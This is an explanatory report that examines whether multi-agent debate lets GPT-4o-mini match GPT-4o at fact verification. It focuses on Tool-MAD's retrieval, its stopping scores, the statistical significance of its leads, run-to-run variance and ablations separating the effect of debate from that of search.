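# Can debate let a small, cheap language model match a larger one at verification?

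## What is multi-agent debate, and what would it mean for a cheap model to match a larger one?

Multi-agent debate runs a language model (a program that has learned from a lot of text how to write more of it) as several agents at once. Each agent answers the same question, reads what the others wrote and revises its own answer. A vote or another model then decides the final answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) described the version that many later studies start from. The paper took its inspiration from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which treats intelligence as the product of many interacting parts.

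The word "debate" has another use in AI research. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that people could keep some oversight of systems more able than themselves. In the procedure of Du and colleagues, the agents read one another's responses, none has to defend a side, and the aim is only to reach a better answer.

A debate calls the model several times, rather than once as in an ordinary query. This is expensive with a large model, but it might be worthwhile with a small one if a few cheap copies could check facts as well as one expensive model does.

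### Backbones and the price of a token

The model used for the agents is called the system's backbone. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs through its weights again for each new one. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses a common approximation of about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token, where *N* is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for that token. By this rule, a 500-token answer takes about 8 trillion operations for a model of 8 billion parameters and about 70 trillion for a model of 70 billion, so one answer from the larger model takes as much arithmetic as nearly nine from the smaller.

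The approximation leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones and grows quickly with the length of the text. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost of a token as depending on how fast chips can fetch weights from memory and pass data to one another, as well as on arithmetic. The ratio of two models' parameter counts is therefore only a rough guide to the ratio of their costs.

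The price gap users see between small and large models varies widely. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) listed that small model at 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. Willison (2024) calculated that GPT-4o, the larger model, then cost 33 times as much for reading and 25 times as much for writing. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged a hundred times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on its price list is only fourfold. Whether a debate saves money therefore depends heavily on the pair of models. Assuming answers of similar length, six calls to the small model cost far less than one call to the large model at a hundredfold gap, but more at a fourfold gap.

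### The basic protocol

The procedure of Du and colleagues has four steps.

1. A program sends the same question to every agent, and each answers without seeing the others. The agents are copies of one model, but a model chooses its words partly at random, so the copies often disagree.
2. In the exchange, the program copies the other agents' answers, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt.
3. The prompt asks each agent for an updated response. The agent may keep its answer or change it.
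4. The program repeats the exchange and the revision for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, it takes the majority answer.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. Their worked examples count the independent answers as round one, so the agents write six answers and have one exchange. Over *r* rounds, *n* agents write *n* × *r* answers and read *n*(*n* − 1)(*r* − 1) answers by other agents in total. Three agents over three rounds therefore write nine answers and read twelve. Because the reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, Du and colleagues also tried summarising the other answers before passing them on, which improved the results on arithmetic problems.

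The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt described the other agents' answers "as additional advice", the agents took longer to agree and were right more often than under a plainer wording.

Some systems replace the final vote with a judge, a model that reads the debate and gives the answer. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two debaters. One reads from a stored collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. If they have not agreed on an answer by the last round, a judge receives the claim, the whole debate, and scores for how well each debater's answers fit the retrieved documents and the question.

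An invented example illustrates the basic protocol. Three agents check the claim "The Danube flows through five national capitals"; the correct count is four. Agent A lists Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade, and answers "refuted". Agent B lists the same four plus Bucharest and answers "supported". Agent C also answers "supported" but names no cities. A vote at this point would return the wrong label, two to one. The agents then read each other's answers. B sees that A's list omits Bucharest, rechecks its own, and corrects itself, since Bucharest lies well north of the river. C, which had no list, adopts A's. The final vote is three to none for "refuted".

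The debate could just as easily have ended with A outnumbered and changing its answer. Du and colleagues describe their agents as relatively "agreeable", and they note under one of their examples, about a computer scientist's country of birth, that the fact the agents converge on is not necessarily correct.

### Fact verification and how researchers score it

Fact verification means labelling a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Jeong and colleagues scored their system on four public datasets of such claims:

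- Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 short claims by restating or altering sentences from Wikipedia.
- Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, collected 87,026 longer claims whose evidence may lie in Wikipedia's tables as well as its sentences.
- Park, Min and colleagues (2021), in *FAVIQ*, turned questions that people had typed into Google, some of them ambiguous, into 188,000 claims with only two labels, support and refute.
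- Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, took 4,568 real claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations and added a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking.

The distinction between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" is partly a convention. Suppose a claim says "Shakira is Canadian" and Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough evidence", because a person can hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues told theirs to ask whether the claim would have misled them, and under that rule Wikipedia's description refutes it. A model that knows everything relevant about Shakira can therefore still choose the wrong label under one of the two rules.

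This matters because Jeong and colleagues use exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if its label is identical to the dataset's label. The score is the percentage of claims labelled correctly, and it does not reflect whether the model found the right evidence. Thorne and colleagues also required systems to return the right evidence sentences for supported and refuted claims. Their best system scored 50.91% on labels alone and 31.87% when the evidence had to be right as well.

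The number of labels also varies across datasets, but the prompt may not change to match. The prompts that Jeong and colleagues print offer the usual three labels. In FAVIQ, "not enough evidence" is never the right answer, and in AVERITEC, a model limited to three labels will always miss the claims that carry the fourth, about 6% of the test set.

To interpret a score, we also need to know what a program could get without reading the claims. Thorne and colleagues balanced the three labels in their test set, so random guessing would score about 33%. FAVIQ has two balanced labels, so guessing would score about 50%. In AVERITEC, 62% of the test claims are labeled "refuted", because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. A program that always gave that answer would score 62%. A perfect score on AVERITEC is also unrealistic, because human annotators don't fully agree on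 the labels. When a second group re-annotated 100 claims, its agreement with the first group was 0.619, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### What the model may read, and how often it may answer

Any such test depends on two choices, and studies often change both at once. The first is what the model may read. In closed-book answering, the model relies on what it learned in training. With retrieval, it can also read documents fetched from a fixed collection or the web.

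The difference can be large. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), a paper on fact-checking with small models, GPT-4o scored 53.2% on AVERITEC's development claims without evidence, while InFact, a system that gave GPT-4o a store of web articles, scored 72.4%. InFact does more than retrieve documents, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap. Because 61% of the development claims are refuted, a program that always answers "refuted" would score higher than GPT-4o did without evidence. GPT-4o without evidence is therefore an easy baseline to match.

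The other choice is how many times to call the model. A single pass calls it once and uses that answer. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, samples several independent answers and takes the most common one.

Voting makes a model more likely to give the answer it already favors. If a model is right 60% of the time on a claim with two possible labels, a majority vote over nine samples will be right about 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right about 27% of the time. Debate includes a vote of this kind, so part of any gain from debate may come from the voting.

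To find out how much, a researcher needs a budget-matched comparison, in which both sides may use the same amount of some named resource. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) matches the number of answers. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers, so the debate is compared with a vote over nine independent samples from the same model. The choice of resource matters because debaters also have to read each other's answers, so the two sides can write the same amount and still differ in total tokens.

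### What "matches a larger model" can hide

Jeong and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, debating with search tools, outscored GPT-4o on all four datasets. A reader could take such a result as an answer to any of three quite different questions.

- Does the cheap system beat the larger model alone? Here one side has debate, retrieval and many calls, and the other has a single pass from memory. A win shows that the whole package is useful to somebody whose only alternative is to ask the larger model directly. It cannot show which part of the package did the work.
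- Does the cheap system beat the larger model with the same tools? Once both sides can search, the larger model no longer loses points merely for lacking a document. If the cheap system still keeps up, debate has made up for a difference in size. If it falls behind, the earlier win came at least partly from access to evidence.
- Does the cheap system beat the same cheap model, sampled repeatedly? The samples need the same search tools and the same budget, and then a vote. The only thing left that differs is the exchange.

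Du and colleagues included a majority vote among their baselines. On multiple-choice exam questions, a single agent scored 63.9%, a majority vote 67.0% and debate 71.1%. At face value, voting alone accounts for more than two fifths of debate's gain over a single agent. But each figure has an uncertainty of nearly five points, so this share is only suggestive.

People who call debate a capability multiplier may likewise mean one of two things. In the weak sense, a capability multiplier is any procedure that improves what a given model can do. Comparing the cheap model with and without debate is enough to test this, and requiring it to beat the larger model working alone is a harder version of the same test. In the strict sense, the procedure must improve the model more than spending the same resources another way would. The budget-matched vote tests this directly, because it uses the same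 model and the same number of calls, and differs from debate only in that the agents don't read each other's answers.

Comparing the cheap system with a larger model that has the same tools can also test the strict sense, but only if both cost the same. A user who can pay for nine cheap calls and a dozen searches could have spent the money on one search and one call to the larger model, and that also counts as "another way". If the costs differ, the comparison shows whether the cheap system matches the larger model, but not whether debate was the best use of the money.

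Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheap model scores 50% alone, the larger model scores 60% alone, and the cheap model scores 70% with search and debate. The weak claim holds. But if the cheap model also scores 70% without debate, using the same search tools and a vote over nine samples, then search and sampling explain the whole gain.

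## How did GPT-4o-mini outscore GPT-4o at fact verification, and is the margin larger than chance?

Jeong and colleagues' system, Tool-MAD, uses multi-agent debate with tools. On their four datasets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 47.0% alone and 71.0% with Tool-MAD, while GPT-4o averaged 58.9% alone. The researchers tested 200 claims per dataset and did not repeat the runs, so some of the gap could come from which claims they sampled and from random variation in the models' answers.

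### Two agents, two sources

One debater, the Wikipedia agent, searches Wikipedia using a database that matches texts by meaning, so a query can find an article that shares few of its words. The web agent searches through Tavily, a commercial search service built for language models. Every query returns three documents.

In the first round, each agent writes a query from the claim, reads its three documents, explains what they show and puts a label on the last line. Neither agent sees the other's work. Each later round has three steps.

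1. The agent receives the claim, its own last query and its opponent's last answer. It either keeps the query or writes a new one.
2. The search tool returns three documents for that query.
3. The agent reads the claim, the documents and the opponent's last answer, then writes a new explanation and a new label.

The prompt for the third step leaves out the agent's own previous answer. A Tool-MAD agent therefore writes a new answer from new documents and its opponent's argument, whereas an agent in Du and colleagues' protocol updates its previous answer. Two Tool-MAD agents could each adopt the other's label and still disagree.

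Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the system's success to rewriting queries. One of their examples is a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in. The first queries returned figures for single seasons, and the system answered "not enough evidence". A later query for "total career RBIs" returned the total, 1,860, and the system chose the right label.

The measured benefit is small, though. When the agents had to search with the original claim in every round, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1.0 on AVERITEC, and stayed the same on FAVIQ. If each test used the standard 200 claims, those drops amount to four, five and two claims.

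### Scoring an answer without knowing the truth

After each round, the system uses a language model to score both answers on two measures. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced these measures for programs that answer questions from retrieved documents.

Faithfulness is the share of an answer that the retrieved documents support. The grading model splits the answer into short statements and checks each one against the documents:

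*F* = (number of supported statements) / (number of statements)

Answer relevance is a measure of whether the answer addresses the question. The grading model looks at the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. A second model turns each of these questions, and the original one, into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The score is the average similarity between the original question *q* and the generated questions *q*ᵢ:

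*AR* = (1/*n*) × [sim(*q*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)]

In Tool-MAD the claim takes the place of the original question.

Neither score measures whether an answer is true. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken document gets full marks for faithfulness, and Es and colleagues designed answer relevance to ignore factual accuracy. They tested both measures on pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Human annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time for faithfulness and 78% of the time for relevance. The faithfulness test was fairly easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with the source text and the other without it. High agreement on such pairs is weak evidence that the measure can separate close answers from two agents that have both read documents.

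Jeong and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for answer relevance, based on the system's typical scores. Most relevance scores were above 0.8. Many faithfulness scores were between 0.7 and 0.8, so a stricter threshold would have prolonged debates over acceptable answers. Because the thresholds reflect typical scores, an answer can meet both and still be wrong. Still, correct answers averaged higher than incorrect ones on both measures in all four datasets.

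### When the debate stops

The debate ends early if both agents give the same label and both answers clear both thresholds. Otherwise the agents go another round, up to three in total. After three rounds, they may have read 18 documents between them.

If the third round also fails the test, the judge decides. It receives scores averaged over the rounds, along with a prompt describing a higher score as a sign of greater reliability. The judge may get a case in which the agents agree, because one low score is enough for a round to fail the test.

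An invented claim illustrates the rule: "The ferry *Solveig* entered service in 1974 and still sails between Arnvik and Hestøy." Suppose the company sold the ship in 2021, so the right label is "refuted".

**Round one.** The Wikipedia agent searches for "Solveig ferry" and finds an article that gives the date and the route but has no news after 2015. It answers "supported". The grading model splits the answer into three statements:

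- *Solveig* entered service in 1974. The article confirms this.
- The ship was built for the route between Arnvik and Hestøy. The article confirms this too.
- The ship still sails there. None of the three documents says so.

Faithfulness is 2/3, or about 0.67, just under the threshold. The web agent finds a news item about a new electric ferry on the route. The item doesn't mention *Solveig*, so the agent answers "not enough evidence". The labels differ and one score is too low, so the debate continues.

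In round two, the Wikipedia agent reads about the electric ferry and changes its query to "Arnvik–Hestøy ferry replacement", which finds an article on the ferry company that mentions the sale. The agent now answers "refuted" in four statements, three of which the documents support, so its faithfulness is 0.75. The grading model writes three questions from the answer, and their similarities to the claim are 0.91, 0.86 and 0.84, so answer relevance is 0.87. The web agent, having seen its opponent's argument that the ship still sails, searches for "Solveig ferry sold" and finds a local report of the sale. It also answers "refuted", with faithfulness of 1.0 and answer relevance of 0.88. The labels match and all four scores are high enough, so the debate ends without the judge.

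The answer's low score in round one came entirely from the part that was wrong. But if an outdated article had stated that *Solveig* still sails, the same wrong answer would have scored 3/3.

Jeong and colleagues describe the stopping rule in two inconsistent ways. In their prose, the system checks each round's scores separately, as in the example. In their pseudocode, it adds each round's scores to a running total and compares the total with the same thresholds. The Wikipedia agent's total after two rounds would then be 1.42, and it would have passed even if its second-round faithfulness had been only 0.04. With a running total, nearly any agreement after the first round ends the debate. Anyone who rebuilds Tool-MAD has to choose one version, and the choice affects how many debates reach a third round.

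### The scores

Jeong and colleagues compared Tool-MAD with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. These are the percentages of claims labelled correctly.

| System | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVERITEC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini in Tool-MAD | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
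| GPT-4o alone | 69.5 | 54.5 | 68.0 | 43.5 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 71.0 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 66.1 |

GPT-4o-mini's gains ranged from 11 points on FEVER to 34.5 on FEVEROUS. Its lead over GPT-4o, which had no search tools, was just as uneven.

Tool-MAD's largest lead over GPT-4o is on AVERITEC, where its 62% is about what a program would score by answering "refuted" every time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both scored well below that. The lead may well be real, but it is stronger evidence that GPT-4o handled these labels badly than that Tool-MAD handled them well.

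### Standard errors of the leads

A score on 200 claims is an estimate of the score on all the claims that the researchers could have drawn. Its standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are either right or wrong, where *p* is the score and *n* the number of claims:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

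Tool-MAD's 73% score on FEVER has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27/200), or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 67% to 79%.

Jeong and colleagues published the same interval, which they obtained by bootstrapping. A program draws 200 claims at random from the 200 tested, allowing repeats, and calculates the score on that draw. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple scores like these, and the formula reproduces all four published intervals to within about a point.

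The intervals cover only Tool-MAD's own scores, however. GPT-4o's scores are also estimates, so a test of the lead has to include both errors. When two scores come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The published intervals are in the second column below. The figures for the leads follow from the scores and the two formulas.

| Dataset | Tool-MAD, 95% interval | Lead over GPT-4o | Standard error of lead | 95% interval of lead |
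|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 67 to 79 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −5.4 to 12.4 |
| FEVEROUS | 66 to 78 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 7.7 to 26.3 |
| FAVIQ | 72 to 83 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.8 to 18.2 |
| AVERITEC | 56 to 69 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 8.9 to 28.1 |

The lead on FEVEROUS and AVERITEC is more than three and a half times its standard error. If the two systems were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The lead on FEVER is smaller than its standard error, so it can't be distinguished from zero with these data.

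The FAVIQ lead is borderline. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which passes the usual 5% limit. But testing four datasets gives four chances of a lucky result, so a common correction divides the limit by four. The FAVIQ lead doesn't meet the resulting limit of 1.25%.

Averaged over the four datasets, the full Tool-MAD system led GPT-4o alone by 12.1 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Chance in the choice of claims can't plausibly explain a lead that large. It's safe to conclude that Tool-MAD did better on this mix of datasets, but not that it did better on each one.

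The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is much weaker. It averages 4.9 points, again with a standard error of 2.3, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 9.3. Most of it comes from AVERITEC, where Tool-MAD led by 13 points. On the other three datasets the lead averages 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.6, and on FAVIQ it is a single claim, 155 correct against 154. Jeong and colleagues write that Tool-MAD "consistently achieves higher accuracy" than DeepSeek-R1 on all tasks. Its scores are higher on all four datasets, but three of the differences are too small to be strong evidence that it is more accurate.

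The same goes for the comparison with MADKE, Tool-MAD's nearest rival among debate systems, which fetches documents once before the debate begins. MADKE averaged 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and Tool-MAD's lead of 3.0 points has a standard error of 2.3 points.

### Comparing the systems claim by claim

The calculation above treats the two systems as if they had sat different exams. If they answered the same 200 claims, as seems likely, a paired test would be sharper. Some claims are hard for every model, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores at once, leaving the difference between them largely unaffected. Miller gives the standard error for this case, where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' results on individual claims:

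SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the FEVER lead would fall from 4.5 points to 3.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many thousands of pairs of models and suggests a rule of thumb that gives a similar figure. Under that rule, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which for FEVER would be a little over 3 points. With either estimate, a lead of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

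Jeong and colleagues did not publish results for individual claims, so the actual correlation is unknown. It's still possible to work out what it would have to be, using McNemar's test, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend for comparing two systems on the same questions. The test ignores every claim that both systems got right or both got wrong. It counts the claims that only the first system got right (*a*) and those that only the second got right (*b*), and computes

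χ² = (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*)

A result above 3.84 passes the 5% limit.

On FEVER, Tool-MAD labelled 146 claims correctly and GPT-4o 139, so *a* − *b* is 7 and the numerator is 36. The result exceeds 3.84 only if nine or fewer claims were labelled correctly by one system and incorrectly by the other, for example eight that only Tool-MAD got right and one that only GPT-4o did. So few disagreements are very unlikely, because Tool-MAD works from six or more documents and GPT-4o works from memory. A paired test would almost certainly fail to show that the FEVER lead is larger than chance.

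Comparing the two systems claim by claim could help with FAVIQ, where Tool-MAD led by 19 claims. That lead would be statistically significant, even after correcting for four tests, if one system was right and the other wrong on no more than 51 of the 200 claims. Publishing which claims each system got right would show whether this is the case.

Testing more claims would help too. FEVER has more than the roughly 2,600 needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.5 points without pairing. With pairing and a correlation of 0.5, about 1,300 would be enough.

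### What a second run would show

The same system can label the same claim differently on another try. Jeong and colleagues explain that repeating a debate with so many model calls would have been too expensive, so they supplement their single run with bootstrap intervals. These intervals come from resampling the results of that run, without having the models answer again.

Suppose two systems each score 73% on the same 200 claims. System A always gives the same answer to the same claim, while System B has a 73% chance of being right each time it checks any claim. A bootstrap gives both the same interval, about 67% to 79%. If both were run again on the same claims, A would score exactly 73%, while B's score would typically shift by about 3 points.

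Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a model may give to the same question. With only one answer per question, a bootstrap estimates only their total. The standard errors in the table above therefore make some allowance for prediction noise, as long as it is independent from one claim to the next. They don't separate it from data noise, and they don't account for anything that shifts many answers together from one run to the next.

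Repeated runs of other systems give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences in the calculation.

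Those differences can grow. In one pair of runs, the coding agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. It then used different search commands, and only the second run solved the task. The same could happen in a debate with retrieval, since a slightly different query may return different documents and so change the answer that the opponent reads next. But the effect may be smaller in Tool-MAD, because checking a claim usually involves far fewer steps than a coding task.

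Mustahsan and colleagues studied a task closer to fact-checking. They asked a range of models 50 questions that require facts from several documents, repeating each question 64 times. For GPT-4o with web search, about 26% of the variation in results came from the model answering the same question correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. For GPT-5 with web search, the figure was about 50%. If Tool-MAD behaved the same way, its FEVER score would vary between runs on the same 200 claims with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.2 points.

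Debates among small models can be much less stable than that, depending on the task. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of debate three times each on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues' protocol had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.8 points on medical exam questions, but up to 8.5 points on arithmetic. A variant that filters out low-confidence answers had a standard deviation of almost 25 points on arithmetic with the smallest model.

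Experiments at this scale are cheap enough to repeat. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports five runs each of ordinary debate and two alternatives, on two small models and the full test sets of its benchmarks. The three methods share a random seed within each run, which allows a paired test across runs. Both alternatives beat ordinary debate on both models at the 5% level, but two of the four confidence intervals came close to zero. In those cases, a single run could easily have been misleading.

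Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs of each system and detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine. By their method, and with the spread estimated above, detecting Tool-MAD's 3.5-point lead on FEVER would take about four to seven runs of each system. Even then, the result would hold only for the 200 claims tested.

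In fairness to Jeong and colleagues, repeating the test isn't the best way to get a precise score on a small budget. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of answers, trying more questions once reduces the error more than trying fewer questions several times, so checking 200 claims once gives a better estimate than checking 100 claims twice. But only repeating the test can show whether the system would do as well on another day, which is a serious question for Tool-MAD because one of its agents searches the live web.

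### Evidence that changes between runs

The Wikipedia agent searches a fixed collection, while the web agent depends on what Tavily returns at the time. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a study of how researchers test web-browsing agents, lists the user's location, the time of the run and temporary server changes among the reasons live web results differ.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) object to live search in tests for the same reason, and because outsiders can't see how the search company ranks pages. They built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult questions, so they could change the search method while keeping everything else the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a newer method that matches meaning.

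Search quality alone made a 14-point difference, more than Tool-MAD's average lead over GPT-4o. The questions were much harder to research than most FEVER claims, and a routine update to a search service would probably have a far smaller effect. But such an update could help or hurt on many claims at once, which the standard errors above do not account for. It would also change only Tool-MAD's score, because GPT-4o answered from memory.

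Newer evidence can lower the score. For a claim about the Fort Myers Police Department, the web agent found that the police chief had recently died, which suggested the answer "refuted". The dataset's label, "supported", dated from before the death, so exact-match scoring counts the more current answer as a mistake. Such cases will become more common as the datasets age. On other claims, a later search may find evidence that was missing before, so it's hard to predict whether Tool-MAD would score higher or lower today.

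### Three rounds, chosen on FEVER

Jeong and colleagues picked the three-round limit by testing Tool-MAD on FEVER with one to four rounds. Accuracy was lowest with one round, rose until the third and dipped slightly at the fourth. They then reported the three-round score on FEVER as a main result.

Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky settings as well as good ones. If all four round limits were equally good and their scores varied independently, with the standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.2 points estimated earlier, the highest score would be about 1.6 to 2.3 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because debates with different limits can share their early rounds, and some of the improvement up to round three may be genuine. If the test of rounds used different claims from the main test, the bias largely disappears. Still, GPT-4o had no setting for the researchers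 to tune, and two points would be more than half of Tool-MAD's lead on FEVER.

The practice is common in debate research. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, run each debate for two rounds and report the better result. For Tool-MAD, the practice casts doubt only on the FEVER score, because the researchers did not use the other three datasets to choose the limit. FEVER is large enough that they could have chosen the limit using one set of claims and reported the score on another.

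## How much of the gain comes from debate and how much from search?

Most of Tool-MAD's gain appeared only when the agents could search. Jeong and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, always on GPT-4o-mini, and debate without tools accounted for less than 5 of the 24 points. Their tests don't show whether the agents needed to debate the documents, since a single call with the same documents might have done as well. Researchers working on other systems have compared the two more directly, with mixed results.

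### What each part of Tool-MAD adds

The first two rows of the table are single passes without search. In the others, two agents follow Tool-MAD's procedure, and only their tools differ. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Set-up | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVERITEC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| One call, told to think step by step | 66.5 | 31.0 | 67.0 | 33.5 | 49.5 |
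| Debate, no search | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Debate, one agent searches the web | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Debate, one agent searches Wikipedia | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Debate, both search the web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Debate, both search Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Tool-MAD, one searches each | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

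Debate without search raised the average from 47.0 to 51.8, a gain of 4.8 points. Giving both agents the same search tool added 11.3 points, bringing the average to about 63, and giving them different tools added another 7.9, bringing it to 71.0.

The 4.8-point gain may overstate the effect of the exchange. Its standard error is 2.4 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from AVERITEC, and there was no improvement on FEVER. Some of the gain may also come from making debaters explain their reasoning before they choose a label, since telling a single copy of GPT-4o-mini to think step by step raised its average to 49.5.

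MAD, a different debate system without retrieval, did about as well, averaging 52.9 with GPT-4o-mini. Its agents argue "tit for tat". With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, MAD lowered the average from 58.4 to 45.9. Jeong and colleagues observe that MAD often defaults to "not enough evidence" when it has too little information.

Without search, the debate averaged 7 points below GPT-4o alone, which scored 58.9. It beat GPT-4o only on AVERITEC, by 45.0 to 43.5, a difference of three claims. When both agents had the same search tool, the debate led GPT-4o by about 4 points on average, which is less than two standard errors, and it still trailed on FEVER. The debate had a clear lead only when it combined Wikipedia and web search.

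Much of the benefit of search came from giving it to one agent. When only one agent could search Wikipedia, the average was 61.1. The other agent had no documents but could read its opponent's explanation of them. Letting that agent search Wikipedia too raised the average by only 2 points, while letting it search the web instead raised it by 10.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that two agents with the same tool find overlapping documents, which limits the range of arguments. The overlap also limits the evidence. In the first round, two Wikipedia agents that send similar queries may retrieve the same three documents, while a Wikipedia agent and a web agent are likely to retrieve six different ones. The mixed pair may have won because it read more documents, and debate may not have been needed.

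### Rewritten queries, stability scores and further rounds

The other parts of Tool-MAD had smaller effects. Without query rewriting, Tool-MAD would still average 69.6. In that case, because both agents search with the original claim every round, the Wikipedia agent should get the same three documents each time, and the web agent probably gets nearly the same three. So about six documents were enough for almost the whole gain.

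The stability scores, Jeong and colleagues' name for faithfulness and answer relevance together, helped on all four datasets. The largest gain was 4.5 points on FAVIQ, or nine claims. But the version without the scores also had to run every round, while the version with them could stop early. Jeong and colleagues think that overlong debates can amplify errors, and they use this to explain the slight drop in accuracy at round four. Some of the benefit of the scores could therefore come from stopping debates early.

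The test of different round limits comes closest to measuring the effect of debate alone, because agents limited to one round never read each other's answers. But agents also search again in later rounds, so the improvement on FEVER up to the third round could come from new documents as well as from the opponent's arguments. Letting the agents search only in the first round would separate the two effects.

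### Was the single agent with search a fair test?

The split above depends on adding debate first and search second. Reversing the order requires testing a single agent with search, which Jeong and colleagues did. Their agent used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool, and it could search Wikipedia but not the web. It averaged 44.0, 3 points below GPT-4o-mini without search. Taken at face value, this would mean that search is harmful on its own and that debate makes it useful.

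The individual scores make that hard to believe. The ReAct agent scored 62.0 on FEVER and 66.0 on FAVIQ, close to the debate in which one agent searched Wikipedia. But it scored only 24.0 on both FEVEROUS and AVERITEC, where that debate scored 57.5 and 58.0. Jeong and colleagues blame the low scores on irrelevant or incomplete documents. Yet giving one debater Wikipedia search raised the scores on those two datasets by 17.5 and 13 points, so the searches must have found something useful. Perhaps the ReAct agent answered "not enough evidence" whenever a search returned nothing useful. A breakdown of its labels would show whether it did.

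A much simpler set-up scored far above the 24% in another study. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini already retrieved evidence for 500 AVERITEC claims and asked it to reason step by step in one call. The model labelled 62.8% of the claims correctly, about the same as the full Tool-MAD's 62.0%, though the two tests used different claims, evidence and prompts. The 62.8% is not impressive in itself, because always answering "refuted" would score 61% on the *Debating Truth* claims.

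ReAct scored poorly with Llama-3.3-70B as well as with GPT-4o-mini, lowering Llama's AVERITEC score from 51.0 to 35.5. The 44.0 average is therefore better evidence of a problem with this use of ReAct than of what search can do without debate.

### The missing condition: one call that reads both agents' documents

Jeong and colleagues' results don't show how much of the gain came from adding a second source and how much from adding a second agent. Their single agent had one source, and every system they tested with both sources also used debate. A fair test, which they did not run, would give a single GPT-4o-mini call the claim and everything that both agents retrieved, then ask for a label.

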